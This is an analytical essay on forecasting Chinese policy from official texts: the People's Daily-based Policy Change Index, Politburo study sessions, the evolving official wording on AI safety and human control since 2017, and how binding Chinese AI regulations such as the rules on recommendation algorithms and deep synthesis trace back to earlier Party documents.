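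The three failures have sensible explanations. Mao kept his plans for 1966 secret. In 1989 the paper printed barely a hundred words about the killings on the day they happened, and the 2008 stimulus responded to a shock that nobody in Beijing had planned. But these explanations imply that the index can work only for policies that leaders plan well ahead and want to advertise. Those are also the policies that an attentive newspaper reader is most likely to notice.

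The published record is inconsistent on whether the index predicted the Cultural Revolution. The introduction to *Reading China* lists it among the events that the index "picks up", but the results section counts it as one the index failed to predict. Hsu and Fan follow the introduction and credit the index with predicting it.

### The Hong Kong version

In June 2019, huge protests broke out in Hong Kong against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Many people feared that Beijing would send in the army, as it had in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. In *Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns*, Chan and Zhong (2020) adapted their method to predict whether it would.

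Chan and Zhong trained a network on 155 *People's Daily* articles about the Tiananmen protests, published from 26 April 1989, when the leadership took a hard line, to the day of the crackdown. The network learned to estimate the date of each sentence. The newspaper's language had grown harsher over those weeks, with "demonstrators" becoming "rioters", so a later date indicated greater tension. They then applied the network to 314 articles about Hong Kong. For each day, they averaged the results for the harshest sentences in the harshest articles and converted that average into a date in 1989.

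On 3 August 2019 the newspaper praised the restraint of the Hong Kong police, and the index stood at around 10 May 1989. Two days later the newspaper demanded an immediate return to order, and the index rose to 26 May, nine days before the Tiananmen crackdown. The index reached 26 May again on 13 and 14 November. As a comparison, Chan and Zhong ran the same network on 77 articles about Hong Kong's smaller protests of 2014, which ended without military action. The index never went past 17 May and had fallen to 5 May by the end.

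These dates sound more alarming than they should. The training articles cover less than six weeks, all leading up to a massacre, so the network will assign even mild criticism of protesters a date within six weeks of one. It had no example of a protest that ended peacefully. Chan and Zhong acknowledge much of this, saying that the index is not a probability and calling their validation "partial". They also point out that its peaks coincided with signs of military readiness, such as an anti-riot drill near the border. That is decent evidence that the index follows tension, but much weaker evidence that it distinguishes a crackdown from a threat.

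The army never moved against the protesters. Hong Kong's police fought them in November 2019, and the protests faded when Covid arrived in early 2020. On 30 June 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, and the police used it to arrest much of the opposition. *Crackdown* (Hui 2020) calls what Hong Kong faced "Tiananmen 2.0".

The index's peaks in August and November seem best counted as false alarms, because the paper was about a military crackdown and soldiers did not clear the streets. If a "Tiananmen-like crackdown" can also mean the end of organised opposition, the peaks were correct warnings, eleven and seven months ahead. The project's website, Policy Change Index, later noted that the issue "reemerged in 2020" with the security law. That is true, but counting the law as a success would broaden the forecast after the fact.

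Human readers had noticed the harsher language too. Pei, in *China hinting at Tiananmen-style crackdown in Hong Kong*, compared it to the rhetoric before June 1989 and warned of a deadly climax. *Is a crackdown coming in Hong Kong?*, an opinion piece in The New York Times, described the same escalation but argued that Beijing was making threats to avoid having to carry them out. A better measure of the language couldn't have settled this disagreement about Beijing's intentions, because a government that is bluffing has good reason to use the same words as one that isn't.

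### The record since 2019

The best evidence for the index is a forecast that Chan and Zhong published in advance. In March 2019, while the United States and China were negotiating over tariffs, they wrote in the *China Business Review* that China would not give way on "structural issues" any time soon, because the front page was giving more space to state-owned companies and industrial policy, the opposite of what Washington wanted. The talks broke down in May. *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*, a brief from the Mercatus Center, which employed Zhong, contrasts the forecast with the optimism of American experts and newspapers at the time.

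The forecast was mostly right. *Reading China* had named three American demands: a smaller state sector, an end to industrial policy and better protection of intellectual property. In the partial trade deal of January 2020, China made commitments on intellectual property but largely did not address the other two demands. Someone who knew only that the Party has defended the state sector for decades could have made an equally accurate forecast.

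The Mercatus Center also describes a warning from 2020, when the paper suddenly gave more prominence to China's military power. Within months, Chinese fighter jets were crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait and Chinese troops were clashing with Indian ones. In the brief, the warning is only a question about whether China was planning "some form of military aggression". Any of three different disputes could fit that description, so it is hard to see what would have counted as a false alarm. According to the brief, tensions then eased and the index returned to normal, but Chinese aircraft have routinely crossed the median line since August 2022.

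The end of China's zero-Covid policy was harder to predict from official texts. Xi reaffirmed the policy around the October 2022 Party congress, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's public forecasting question *Will China announce an end to its zero Covid policy* (2022) noted when it opened in early November. By early December the government was abandoning it. An analysis in the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese elite politics, concludes that Xi decided quickly, under pressure from the economy and nationwide protests. The propaganda came afterwards. Sinocism's *China's Political Discourse December 2022* counted 16 *People's Daily* commentaries that month under the pen name "Zhong Yin", five of them with "optimization" in the headline. A reader who trusted the October texts would have been confidently wrong within two months, and a quarterly index would have been little help.

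The index has also given an odd reading of Xi's rule as a whole. When Zhong launched it, the South China Morning Post's *Predicting Beijing's thinking with the help of artificial intelligence and People's Daily* reported that the program had found "no change" in policy priorities between Xi and Hu. Zhong attributed this to Xi promoting Marxist orthodoxy and market reform at once, much as earlier leaders had mixed reform with its opposite. The finding may be a fair description of economic policy, but it fits poorly with Xi's anti-corruption campaign and the end of presidential term limits.

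Independent evaluations are scarce. RePEc, a database of economics papers, lists three works that cite the first edition of *Reading China*, and Chan and Zhong wrote two of them. Anyone can download the code, but Chan and Zhong can't release the newspaper articles, so to repeat the work an outsider would have to assemble almost two million of them. Chan and Zhong also warn that results will change as the models improve. A later version might show a rise that nobody saw at the time, so an outsider would need the figures as they stood on the day of each forecast. A copy of the project's home page from November 2025 has no figure newer than the last quarter of 2023, so the index may no longer be updated.

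A proper test would need a list of policy changes compiled by someone who hadn't seen the index. Software could now do some of that work. Chang and colleagues trained a classifier to compare pairs of Chinese directives and also ran it on 20,000 pairs from newer documents. They checked ten of those results by hand, and eight were correct. The classifier doesn't forecast changes, because it labels them after both documents are public, but its labels could be used to check forecasts.

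### How a study session comes about

Politburo study sessions look more promising, because the leadership chooses one subject at a time and announces it publicly. Hu Jintao made the sessions a regular practice in December 2002. Lu (2007), in *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, counted 43 in just under five years, or about nine a year, and described how officials prepare them.

The Central Committee's Policy Research Office picks the subject of a session and passes it to the ministry responsible. The ministry assembles a research team and proposes lecturers, whom the Central Committee's General Office has to approve. Sometimes several teams compete to write the lecture. They usually get three months. The two offices then check the text, and officials attend two or three full rehearsals and correct even the lecturers' volume and pace. A session under Hu was supposed to last two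 hours, with two 40-minute lectures, half an hour of discussion, and a ten-minute summary by Hu.

The best reason to watch the sessions is that they take so long to prepare. By the time the public hears of a subject, top officials have been working on it for months, and the ministry that prepared the lecture is often the one that would carry out a new policy. Where the lecturers work can also suggest which part of the government is involved. Of the 87 lecturers Lu counted, more than half came from government, Party or military research institutes, and 29 came from universities. Institutes under the agriculture, education and health ministries supplied speakers on their own ministries' subjects.

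Alice Miller, who studied Chinese leadership politics at Stanford's Hoover Institution for many years, found that sessions had foreshadowed later decisions. Lu is more doubtful, describing their effects as "indirect, slow to materialize, and hard to measure". Many sessions publicised programmes that the leadership had already adopted, such as Hu's plan for a "new socialist countryside". General Office staff told reporters that the meetings mattered more for carrying out policy than for making it. Other sessions marked anniversaries. Seven of the 43 were about history, including one on the Long March, which gave no reason to expect a new policy.

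Miller and Lu can both be right, because a session can easily come before a decision. At nine sessions a year, a Politburo covers about 45 subjects in its five-year term, which include most of what a government does. Chinese ministries publish new documents on nearly all of those subjects anyway, so the base rate of a session being followed by a new document is very high.

Lu also noticed that people outside the leadership use the sessions for their own ends. Campaigners and interest groups can cite a session as an endorsement of what they already wanted. This gives a session some influence that its organisers may not have intended, and makes the first public reactions a poor guide to what the leadership meant.

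### Blockchain, October 2019

On 24 October 2019 the Politburo studied blockchain, the shared digital ledger technology behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Xi called for China to treat it as an important breakthrough in its own innovation and to speed up its development. After the news came out the next day, Bitcoin rose from about $7,500 to more than $10,000 within two days. When the Chinese stock markets reopened on Monday, shares in dozens of companies with some connection to blockchain rose by the daily limit of 10%.

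Investors had predicted both that the government would support blockchain and that it would become friendlier to cryptocurrencies. The readout gave good grounds for the first prediction and very little for the second. It listed trading in digital assets among blockchain's possible uses, but it also called for regulation and for research into the technology's risks. China had closed its cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017, and nothing in Xi's remarks reversed that. Within days, state media warned that support for blockchain was no reason to speculate in virtual currencies. By late November Bitcoin was below $7,000, lower than before the session.

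The industry did receive support, but how soon depends on what one counts. In April 2020, six months after the session, the NDRC included blockchain in its definition of "new infrastructure", a category of favoured investment. The main policy document came in June 2021, almost 20 months after the session, when the industry ministry and the CAC issued guidance on developing the blockchain industry. They cited Xi's remarks at the session as a reason for the guidance, so the link is very clear. But an analyst who had allowed a year for formal guidance would have recorded a false alarm.

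The second prediction failed. In September 2021 the central bank and nine other bodies declared all cryptocurrency business illegal, including trading services that foreign exchanges offered to people in China. An analyst who checked only whether "a major blockchain policy" followed the session could count the ban as a correct prediction, even though it hurt investors who had acted on the signal.

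One apparent success was a coincidence. The legislature passed a cryptography law on 26 October 2019, two days after the leadership's session on blockchain, and some commentators connected the two. But legislators had been discussing the bill since June, and the CAC's regulation of blockchain information services had been in force since February. Outsiders could learn from the session that blockchain had become a higher priority for the leadership, but not which activities the state would encourage or ban, which was what they needed to know to make money.

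Readers could make the same mistake with the Politburo's 2018 and 2025 sessions on AI, because a technology can be a priority for both investment and control at once.

### Military governance, July 2023

The session of 24 July 2023 was about "military governance", meaning how the armed forces are run, and in retrospect it seems to have been the start of a purge. A week later Xi replaced the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles. The defence minister, Li Shangfu, disappeared from public view at the end of August and lost his post in October. In December nine senior officers lost their seats in the legislature.

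That interpretation would have been difficult to reach in July, because the Politburo had held a session on the military late in that month in each of the previous three years, shortly before the army's anniversary on 1 August. Lu describes an earlier one, held on 26 July 2007, on the army's revolutionary origins. The phrase about military governance had also appeared before, in Xi's report to the Party congress in October 2022, so an analyst who counted only new wording as a signal would have recorded nothing.

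The timing makes it unlikely that the session led to the first dismissals. Replacing the heads of a nuclear force takes more than a week to decide, and rumours about the Rocket Force were already circulating that month. If the usual three months of preparation applied, officials chose the subject in the spring. They may have chosen it because investigators had already found something, or the annual military session may have coincided with the scandal, and the public record is consistent with both explanations.

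Two days after the session, the military's equipment department published a notice asking for reports of corruption in procurement going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had run the department for most of those years. Few China-watchers follow the department, but its notice was a much better guide to who might be in trouble than anything the Politburo had published.

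## How the official wording on AI safety has changed since 2017

Chinese leaders often repeat the same phrases about AI. Xi called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" in 2018 and again in 2025, although the technology had changed greatly in between. Because repetition doesn't count as a signal, a phrase is worth recording only when it first appears or when someone more senior first uses it.

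The table gives the main candidates. Where possible, the date is the day on which outsiders could first read the text.

| Date | Text and speaker | Phrase | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan, State Council | 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable, controllable") | The formula, applied to AI |
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo study session, Xi | The same formula | The speaker |
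| September 2021 | Ethical Norms, science ministry's expert committee | 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control") | The wording |
| 28 April 2023 | Politburo meeting on the economy | 重视通用人工智能发展……重视防范风险 ("value the development of general AI … and guarding against risks") | "General AI" in a Politburo readout |
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi | "Always under human control" again | The speaker |
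| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision, Central Committee | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 ("establish an AI safety oversight system") | The call for a dedicated system |
| 26 April 2025 | Politburo study session, Xi | 前所未遇风险挑战 ("unprecedented risks and challenges"); 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 ("technology monitoring, risk warning, emergency response") | Both phrases, applied to AI |
| 28 October 2025 | Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, Central Committee | 加强人工智能治理 ("strengthen AI governance") | Very little |
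| 17 July 2026 | Speech in Shanghai, Xi | "Forestall loss of control" (official English) | The speaker |
| September 2026 | Essay by Chen Yixin, Minister of State Security | "AI security supervision platform" (China Daily's English) | The proposed platform |

Several of these are old phrases that moved up the hierarchy. Such a move can matter as much as a new phrase, but analysts should record the two separately.

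### From "controllable" to "under human control"

The 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also warned, in one paragraph, that AI might change the structure of employment, unsettle law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. Officials should therefore prevent risks early and keep development "safe, reliable and controllable". The word "controllable" had already appeared in the National Security Law of 2015, which called for core network technology to be "secure and controllable" (安全可控). In practice, this meant technology that foreign governments couldn't tamper with or cut off.

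Xi adopted the formula fifteen months later, at the Politburo's first study session on AI. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the readout, the formula takes up part of one sentence near the end of a paragraph about schools, hospitals, care for the elderly and smart cities. Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks" and to protect national security. Nearly everything else he said concerned growth and technological strength, including the need for core technologies to be "firmly grasped in our own hands". A reader in 2018 had little reason to think the Politburo was worried about machines escaping human control.

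The first official text to raise that idea directly came from a lower-level body, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. In September 2021 it published six ethical norms, one of which asked developers to ensure that AI is "always under human control". The committee's 2019 principles had included the heading "safe and controllable", and the new text made clear that humans should have the control. Sheehan calls the norms the first hint that concerns about frontier AI had entered policy discussion, but notes that they were soft law from a single ministry.

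Xi took up the phrase in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a short statement of China's principles for the rest of the world. The phrase was two years old by then, so the change to record is that its use had spread from a ministry's advisers to the General Secretary. A search for new wording would miss this change, and someone who read only Xi would think the idea was new.

Quoting only the line about human control gives a poor idea of the whole Initiative. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* opens by describing the risks of AI as "hard to foresee" (难以预知) and adding fairness to safety, reliability and controllability. The Initiative also opposes using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems, and calls for joint action against terrorists and criminal gangs who misuse the technology.

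The April 2023 Politburo meeting is harder to interpret. It was an ordinary economic meeting, held five months after the release of ChatGPT, and its readout had one sentence on AI, which mentioned risk without naming any specific risks. The sentence used the term 通用人工智能, which can mean artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most tasks, or simply AI with many uses. The term was new to Politburo readouts, but not to official discourse. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) quotes a research goal from the 2017 plan that contains the same term, but also says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not mention general AI by name, which is difficult to reconcile with the quotation.

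### How to check whether a phrase is new: the plenum clause

Analysts have discussed the July 2024 clause on AI oversight more than any other signal, and it is a good example of how to check a phrase. In Sheehan's literal translation, the Party wanted to "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Judging whether this was new, and what it was about, requires three comparisons.

The plenum decision has no good earlier counterpart, because the previous Third Plenum decision to set out a broad programme of reform dates from 2013, before China had an AI policy. The closest earlier text is the Initiative, issued in October 2023, nine months before the plenum. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) traces the oversight system back to it. This is partly right, since the Initiative did propose a system for testing AI and assessing it by level of risk. But Xi addressed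 that proposal to all countries, while the plenum clause was a new instruction to China's own officials and covered supervision in general as well as testing.

The same decision uses different verbs for generative AI and AI safety. In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, Bit Wise counts four mentions of AI, including a promise to "improve" (完善) the mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI. For AI safety, the verb is "establish" (建立). Party drafters choose such verbs with care. China already had a binding rule on generative AI in 2024, so there was something to improve. "Establish" suggests that the drafters thought no system for AI safety existed yet, and so had something other than the chatbot rules in mind.

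Sheehan's reading is based mainly on the clause's position among disaster and public-safety measures, which supports the same conclusion. The line on generative AI appears in a different section, about cyberspace and public opinion.

But the clause shares its sentence with another instruction, to "strengthen the cybersecurity system". An official could reasonably read AI safety as a branch of cybersecurity, concerned with hackers and stolen data, and the bodies that handle cybersecurity in China also write most of its AI rules. The clause's placement is decent evidence that it isn't about censorship, but much weaker evidence on whether it is about disasters or cybersecurity. The surrounding text doesn't mention AI escaping human control.

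The Party publishes official explainers to tell officials what a decision means, so they should settle questions about its wording. The main one is a book from two publishing houses, one under the Party's propaganda department and the other under its personnel department. Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* translates parts of it. Question 97 is why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety, and the answer gives three reasons: the technology is developing quickly, China should avoid the old mistake of "development first, governance later", and it should help to lead global governance, now that the United States has AI safety standards, the European Union has a law and Britain has held a summit.

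The answer, which explains the Party's most important statement on AI safety, lists the dangers as changes to employment, harm to law and social ethics, loss of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. The editors copied this paragraph almost word for word from the 2017 plan, which was then seven years old, and added a sentence about large models and generative AI.

The book's wording shows little sign of concern about frontier AI. It names no particular catastrophe, though a book for the officials who would have to prevent one was the natural place to do so if the leadership had one in mind. However, an editor may have copied the paragraph only to save time. Sheehan found a different emphasis in an article that the *People's Daily* ran in the following weeks, which called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for making general-purpose large models safe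 and controllable. The book has the stronger official backing and the article is more specific, so Sheehan's verdict of "mixed signals" seems fair.

The clause is therefore scored as a new call for a dedicated oversight system, with the kind of risk unspecified. Scoring it as a call for action on severe frontier risks would add something that is in neither the decision nor the book.

### "Unprecedented" risks, and what came after

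The April 2025 Politburo study session is easier to judge because its readout can be compared directly with the one from the 2018 session. In 2018 the Politburo studied the current state of AI and its trends. In 2025 it studied how to strengthen both the development and the supervision of AI, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The 2018 readout covered risk in part of a sentence, while the 2025 readout had a full paragraph on it.

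The adjectives used for AI risks also grew stronger, from "potential" in 2018 to "hard to foresee" in 2023 and "unprecedented" in 2025. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, identified the 2025 statement as the Chinese government's first use of "unprecedented" for AI risks. Some of the force is rhetorical, because Xi paired unprecedented risks with unprecedented opportunities in the same sentence. The pairing soon became a stock phrase, so its reappearance three months later in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is not a separate signal.

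Xi's call for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response was the more useful addition. The wording was new for AI, but Chinese officials commonly use it for epidemics and industrial accidents. In the 2024 plenum decision, the sentence just before the one on AI safety deals with "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" for biosafety. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found similar mechanisms in the 2021 Norms and in the national emergency plan as revised in February 2025.

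ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, suggests that the wording came instead from papers that China's new AI safety association had circulated at the Paris AI summit that February. The papers included a plan for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The timing fits, and some of the association's leading members have advised the government for years. But "early warning" is such a common term in Chinese emergency planning that the shared wording is only weak evidence of a connection.

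The DigiChina collection includes differing views on how much had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the readout showed Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and expected "imminent regulatory action". Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018, and noted that the readout did not mention generative AI, large language models or artificial general intelligence. Wagner and Zhou took a middle position. They thought Xi had amplified existing policy rather than redirected it, and doubted that he would speed up standards committees that already had detailed work plans. Singer's forecast is the easiest of the three views to test, though it has no deadline.

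Both sides also cited the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning. ChinaTalk found it encouraging that Zheng had warned of technology causing "disasters for humanity", and that the 2018 lecturer, Gao Wen, had later co-written a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. Toner and AI Safety in China drew the opposite conclusion because Zheng works on computer vision and has said little about large models. Since the choice of lecturer can so easily support either conclusion, it is best left out of the coding.

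The Central Committee's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, came out that October. The passage on AI is in a section on "Digital China", alongside data markets, the industrial internet and computing power, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. The drafters promised to strengthen AI governance and repeated Xi's April list of laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines, but they left out "unprecedented" risks and the monitoring system. The recommendations were a good opportunity to confirm a turning point in how the Party ranked AI risk, if April had marked one. Still, a plan for the whole economy has little room for any one subject, so the omission hardly amounts to a reversal. The legislature approved the full plan in March 2026, and any governance phrase that it shares with the recommendations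 dates from October 2025.

Most of what Xi said about safety in Shanghai in July 2026 repeated earlier statements. He asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as in April 2025, and for AI to remain under human control, as in October 2023. The new part was his call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes from the official English version. Other Chinese officials had already raised the idea. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. Xi gave the idea his own authority, again in front of an international audience.

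MIRI is an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI, and it wrote the memo to show that China might cooperate. The quotations are useful and carefully referenced. But the memo contains only encouraging statements, so a reader can't use it to judge how typical those statements are.

Chen Yixin's essay of September 2026 can also be compared with one he published in April 2025 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. The earlier essay was a long piece on national security with a single paragraph on AI. He wrote that AI could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power, and closed the paragraph with the usual formula. AI Safety in China said the formula suggested concern about loss of control, but it is weak evidence of that because officials had already been using it for eight years.

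The 2026 essay is entirely about AI. Chen listed six main risks, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) highlights one of them, the threat to the political regime. The first danger detailed in China Daily's summary is that hostile forces will use generative AI and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, followed by espionage, data leaks and foreign restrictions on technology. Chen called for a platform to monitor AI security and for specific laws on research, development, application and oversight.

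One passage does concern a severe frontier risk. Chen warned that AI helps some countries and organisations find weaknesses in computer systems and carry out sophisticated attacks, which could endanger China's critical infrastructure. This danger is more concrete than any in Xi's speeches, but Chen presented it as something foreigners might do to China, so the remedy could be better defences rather than limits on Chinese models.

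### What a word count adds

All of this depends on judgement, and a reader who expects growing concern will tend to notice the sentences that show it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, a statistical study by two researchers in Beijing and Geneva, offers a partial check. It uses official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the European Union's AI Act, the Biden administration's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

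The researchers divided the Chinese texts into words, with the help of a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms, and moved a window of 15 words along them. They then measured whether two terms shared a window more often than chance would predict:

NPMI = log₂ [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain one term, P(y) is the share that contain the other, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means that the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means that they only appear together.

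In the Chinese texts, the word closest to *anquan* was "stability", with a score of 0.242, followed by "testing" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225). "Safety" was closest to "health" in the European texts (0.517) and to "robustness" in the American ones (0.383). *Anquan* was also the best-connected Chinese term, with links to 14 of the 49 other words in the network (a degree centrality of 0.286), compared with 12 for "artificial intelligence" (0.245). The researchers conclude that *anquan* is a "super-node" and that in practice it means the maintenance of social order.

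The figures don't support so strong a claim. "Safety" was also linked to 14 of 49 words in both the European and the American network, so *anquan* is no better connected than its Western counterparts. The method also favoured *anquan* somewhat, because the researchers discarded weak links except those of a few protected terms, including "safety". Fifteen Chinese terms ranked above *anquan* on betweenness, the usual measure of a bridge, although the researchers describe it as the bridge between technical terms and political goals. Betweenness is how often the shortest route between two other words runs through a given word. *Anquan* scored 0.051 and "algorithm" scored 0.286.

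The link between *anquan* and "stability" is based on very little text. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, and 128 of them also contain *anquan*. Each use of a word falls in 15 successive windows, so the 135 windows could come from just nine uses of "stability". *Anquan* appears in 2,294 windows, and fewer than 6% of those contain "stability".

The researchers don't report how many Chinese documents they used, but their scores fit about 6,200 windows, which means the collection had roughly 6,200 words after cleaning. In a collection that small, a single document can shift the results. For instance, words about labelling AI-generated content rank near the top on another measure of influence, perhaps because the collection included China's labelling rules.

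The researchers caution that policy texts may differ from practice, and that three years of documents give only a snapshot. The study gives modest support to the view that Chinese officials often discuss AI safety together with social stability. The second limitation matters more here because the study pooled the years, so it can't show whether that pattern is changing or whether the meaning of *anquan* changed between the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 study session.

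### Growing alarm, or the usual concern with control

Some analysts think China's leadership is slowly becoming worried about severe frontier risks. The best argument for this view is the origin of the wording. Xue Lan chaired the committee behind the 2021 Norms. In October 2023, the month Xi adopted the phrase about human control, Xue and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-authored a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. According to Sheehan, academics influence Chinese policy, so it is at least plausible that Xi means the same thing by the phrase as Xue would.

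Others think the new vocabulary expresses the same political priorities as before. Johnson takes "safe, reliable, and controllable" to mean AI that serves the Party's needs for internal security and military strength. He offers no separate evidence for this interpretation, but some of the texts fit it well. Chen, whose job is to protect the regime, began with political rumours, and even the Initiative mentioned public opinion and social order.

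The word "controllable" is ambiguous, although the 2025 readout is clearer than most. When Xi spoke of chips and software, he used 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), the standard term for freedom from foreign suppliers. When he spoke of risk, he used only "safe, reliable and controllable". So by 2025 the formula probably meant more than technological independence. It could still mean human control of machines or Party control of people, and Xi may see no need to choose between the two.

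A text's audience is a better guide to later policy than its vocabulary. In the texts in the table, Xi spoke of human control or its loss only in the Initiative and in Shanghai, both times to foreign audiences. The Party texts written for Chinese officials (the two study sessions, the plenum decision and the five-year recommendations) name no severe frontier risk. A forecast of a binding Chinese rule against loss of control therefore rests mainly on what Xi has told foreigners.

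## Binding AI rules traced back to earlier official texts

The only way to find measures that earlier official texts did not predict is to start from the measures and search backward. Seven are worth tracing this way: five binding rules, a draft list of export controls, and the restrictions on the AI agent OpenClaw, which authorities sent out as unpublished notices.

A leadership text counts here as specific if it names the technology or activity that the measure governs. Xi's 2018 call for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI came before all seven measures, so counting it would produce a perfect record without helping anyone predict a rule.

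| Measure | First public draft | In force | Earliest specific leadership text | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Central Committee outline, 7 December 2020 | Almost 9 months |
| Deep synthesis (AI-generated media) | 28 January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | The same outline | Almost 14 months |
| Generative AI services | 11 April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | None known | – |
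| Labelling of AI content | 14 September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | None known | – |
| Human-like companion services | 27 December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | None known | – |
| OpenClaw restrictions | No public draft | March 2026 | None known | – |
| Export controls on AI technologies | 16 October 2026 | Not yet | None known | – |

"None known" means the main accounts of the measure mention no earlier official text. A search through every leader's speeches might still find one, most plausibly for the three newest measures.

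### Two hits from one document

Both successful predictions come from a Central Committee outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025, which listed many legal problems for officials to deal with. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) identifies it as the first Party policy document to call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Both items are in a section on internet law, where few people looking for AI policy would have found them. The rule on recommendation algorithms does not contain the term "artificial intelligence".

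That rule governs the software that chooses which news, videos or products people see. It requires companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and to register any algorithm that could sway public opinion. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide for companies by the law firm Han Kun (2026), also lists a ban on unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. The deep synthesis rule requires a digital watermark on AI-generated or edited media and a visible label where the public might be misled.

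The lead times are 263 and 417 days. With a one-year deadline, the outline would count as one hit and one false alarm. With its own 2025 deadline, it would count as two hits, but an analyst would have had to choose between the deadlines in 2020.

Much of this was also public before the outline. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) describes a technical committee that the CAC directed an industry alliance to create in early 2019. Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes were two of the committee's three subjects, and a slide deck on the alliance's website summarised its first year of work. In November and December 2019, the CAC issued two broader rules that required labels on false video and required platforms to promote approved content. An analyst following the CAC would have expected more rules on both subjects regardless of what the Central Committee wrote.

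Sheehan treats the outline as a success for the CAC, which had persuaded the Central Committee to adopt its concerns. The outline was still useful to forecasters because it showed that more regulation would follow the two stopgap rules. But it is weak evidence that regulators take their wording from leaders, since here the regulator seems to have supplied it.

The outline also did not accurately predict the scope of the second rule. The Central Committee had written "deepfakes". In May 2020 Tencent, the company behind WeChat, argued in a report that the word unfairly stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis", a term that had not previously appeared in Chinese state media. The draft the CAC published in January 2022 used Tencent's term, with a much wider definition that covered text as well as faces and voices. The rule was probably milder than one written against deepfakes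 would have been, but it covered far more products. Sheehan couldn't establish how the drafters came to use the term.

### Who shapes a Chinese AI rule

Sheehan argues that most Chinese AI rules have come through a "policy funnel" with four layers, in contrast to the usual picture of Xi deciding and ministries obeying. First, a change in the world, such as a new app or a scandal, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue over solutions, and finally the bureaucracy writes a rule. In practice, ideas move back and forth between the layers.

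The rule on recommendation algorithms began with Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The *People's Daily* published a rebuttal that month. In September 2017 its website ran three articles in three days attacking recommendation algorithms, and the last called on the government to improve its regulations.

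Those articles show the value of reading the Party's newspaper, because they identified the target of regulation almost four years before the CAC published a draft. They were much less useful for predicting the timing and form of the government's response. The authorities started with punishment. The CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017, and the following April the CAC made app stores block downloads of the app for three weeks. A prediction of a rule within a year would have been wrong, even though the authorities had acted.

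The same rule also protects workers whose hours and pay are set by an algorithm, an unusual subject for an internet censor. Sheehan traces these protections to a September 2020 magazine article about food-delivery riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet their apps' deadlines. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and spread quickly. State media joined in the criticism, and in July 2021 the State Council and then seven agencies told platforms to treat riders better. A month later the CAC put similar protections in its draft. In unusually direct evidence for Chinese rule-making, advisers who had worked on the draft told Sheehan that the protections were there because of the article.

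The CAC drafts its rules largely in private. One of its bureaus prepares a text with the help of outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for a single rule. The other bureaus comment, then other ministries, before the CAC publishes a draft. After the public has commented, the ministries see the text again, and some add provisions. For instance, the ban on using recommendation algorithms for monopolistic practices appeared only in the final version, which the competition regulator had co-signed.

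Sheehan's evidence about Xi is less direct. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they had not done so for the AI rules. The rules were also less uncompromising than policies he had driven himself, such as zero-Covid. But Sheehan wrote in 2023 and early 2024, before Xi led the second Politburo session on AI, so Xi's involvement may have grown since.

Sheehan's method also can't show how many scandals led to no rule, because it works backwards from finished rules. As a forecasting tool, the funnel has produced at least one false alarm. In 2023 Sheehan thought a draft of a national AI law could appear by the end of 2024, but none did.

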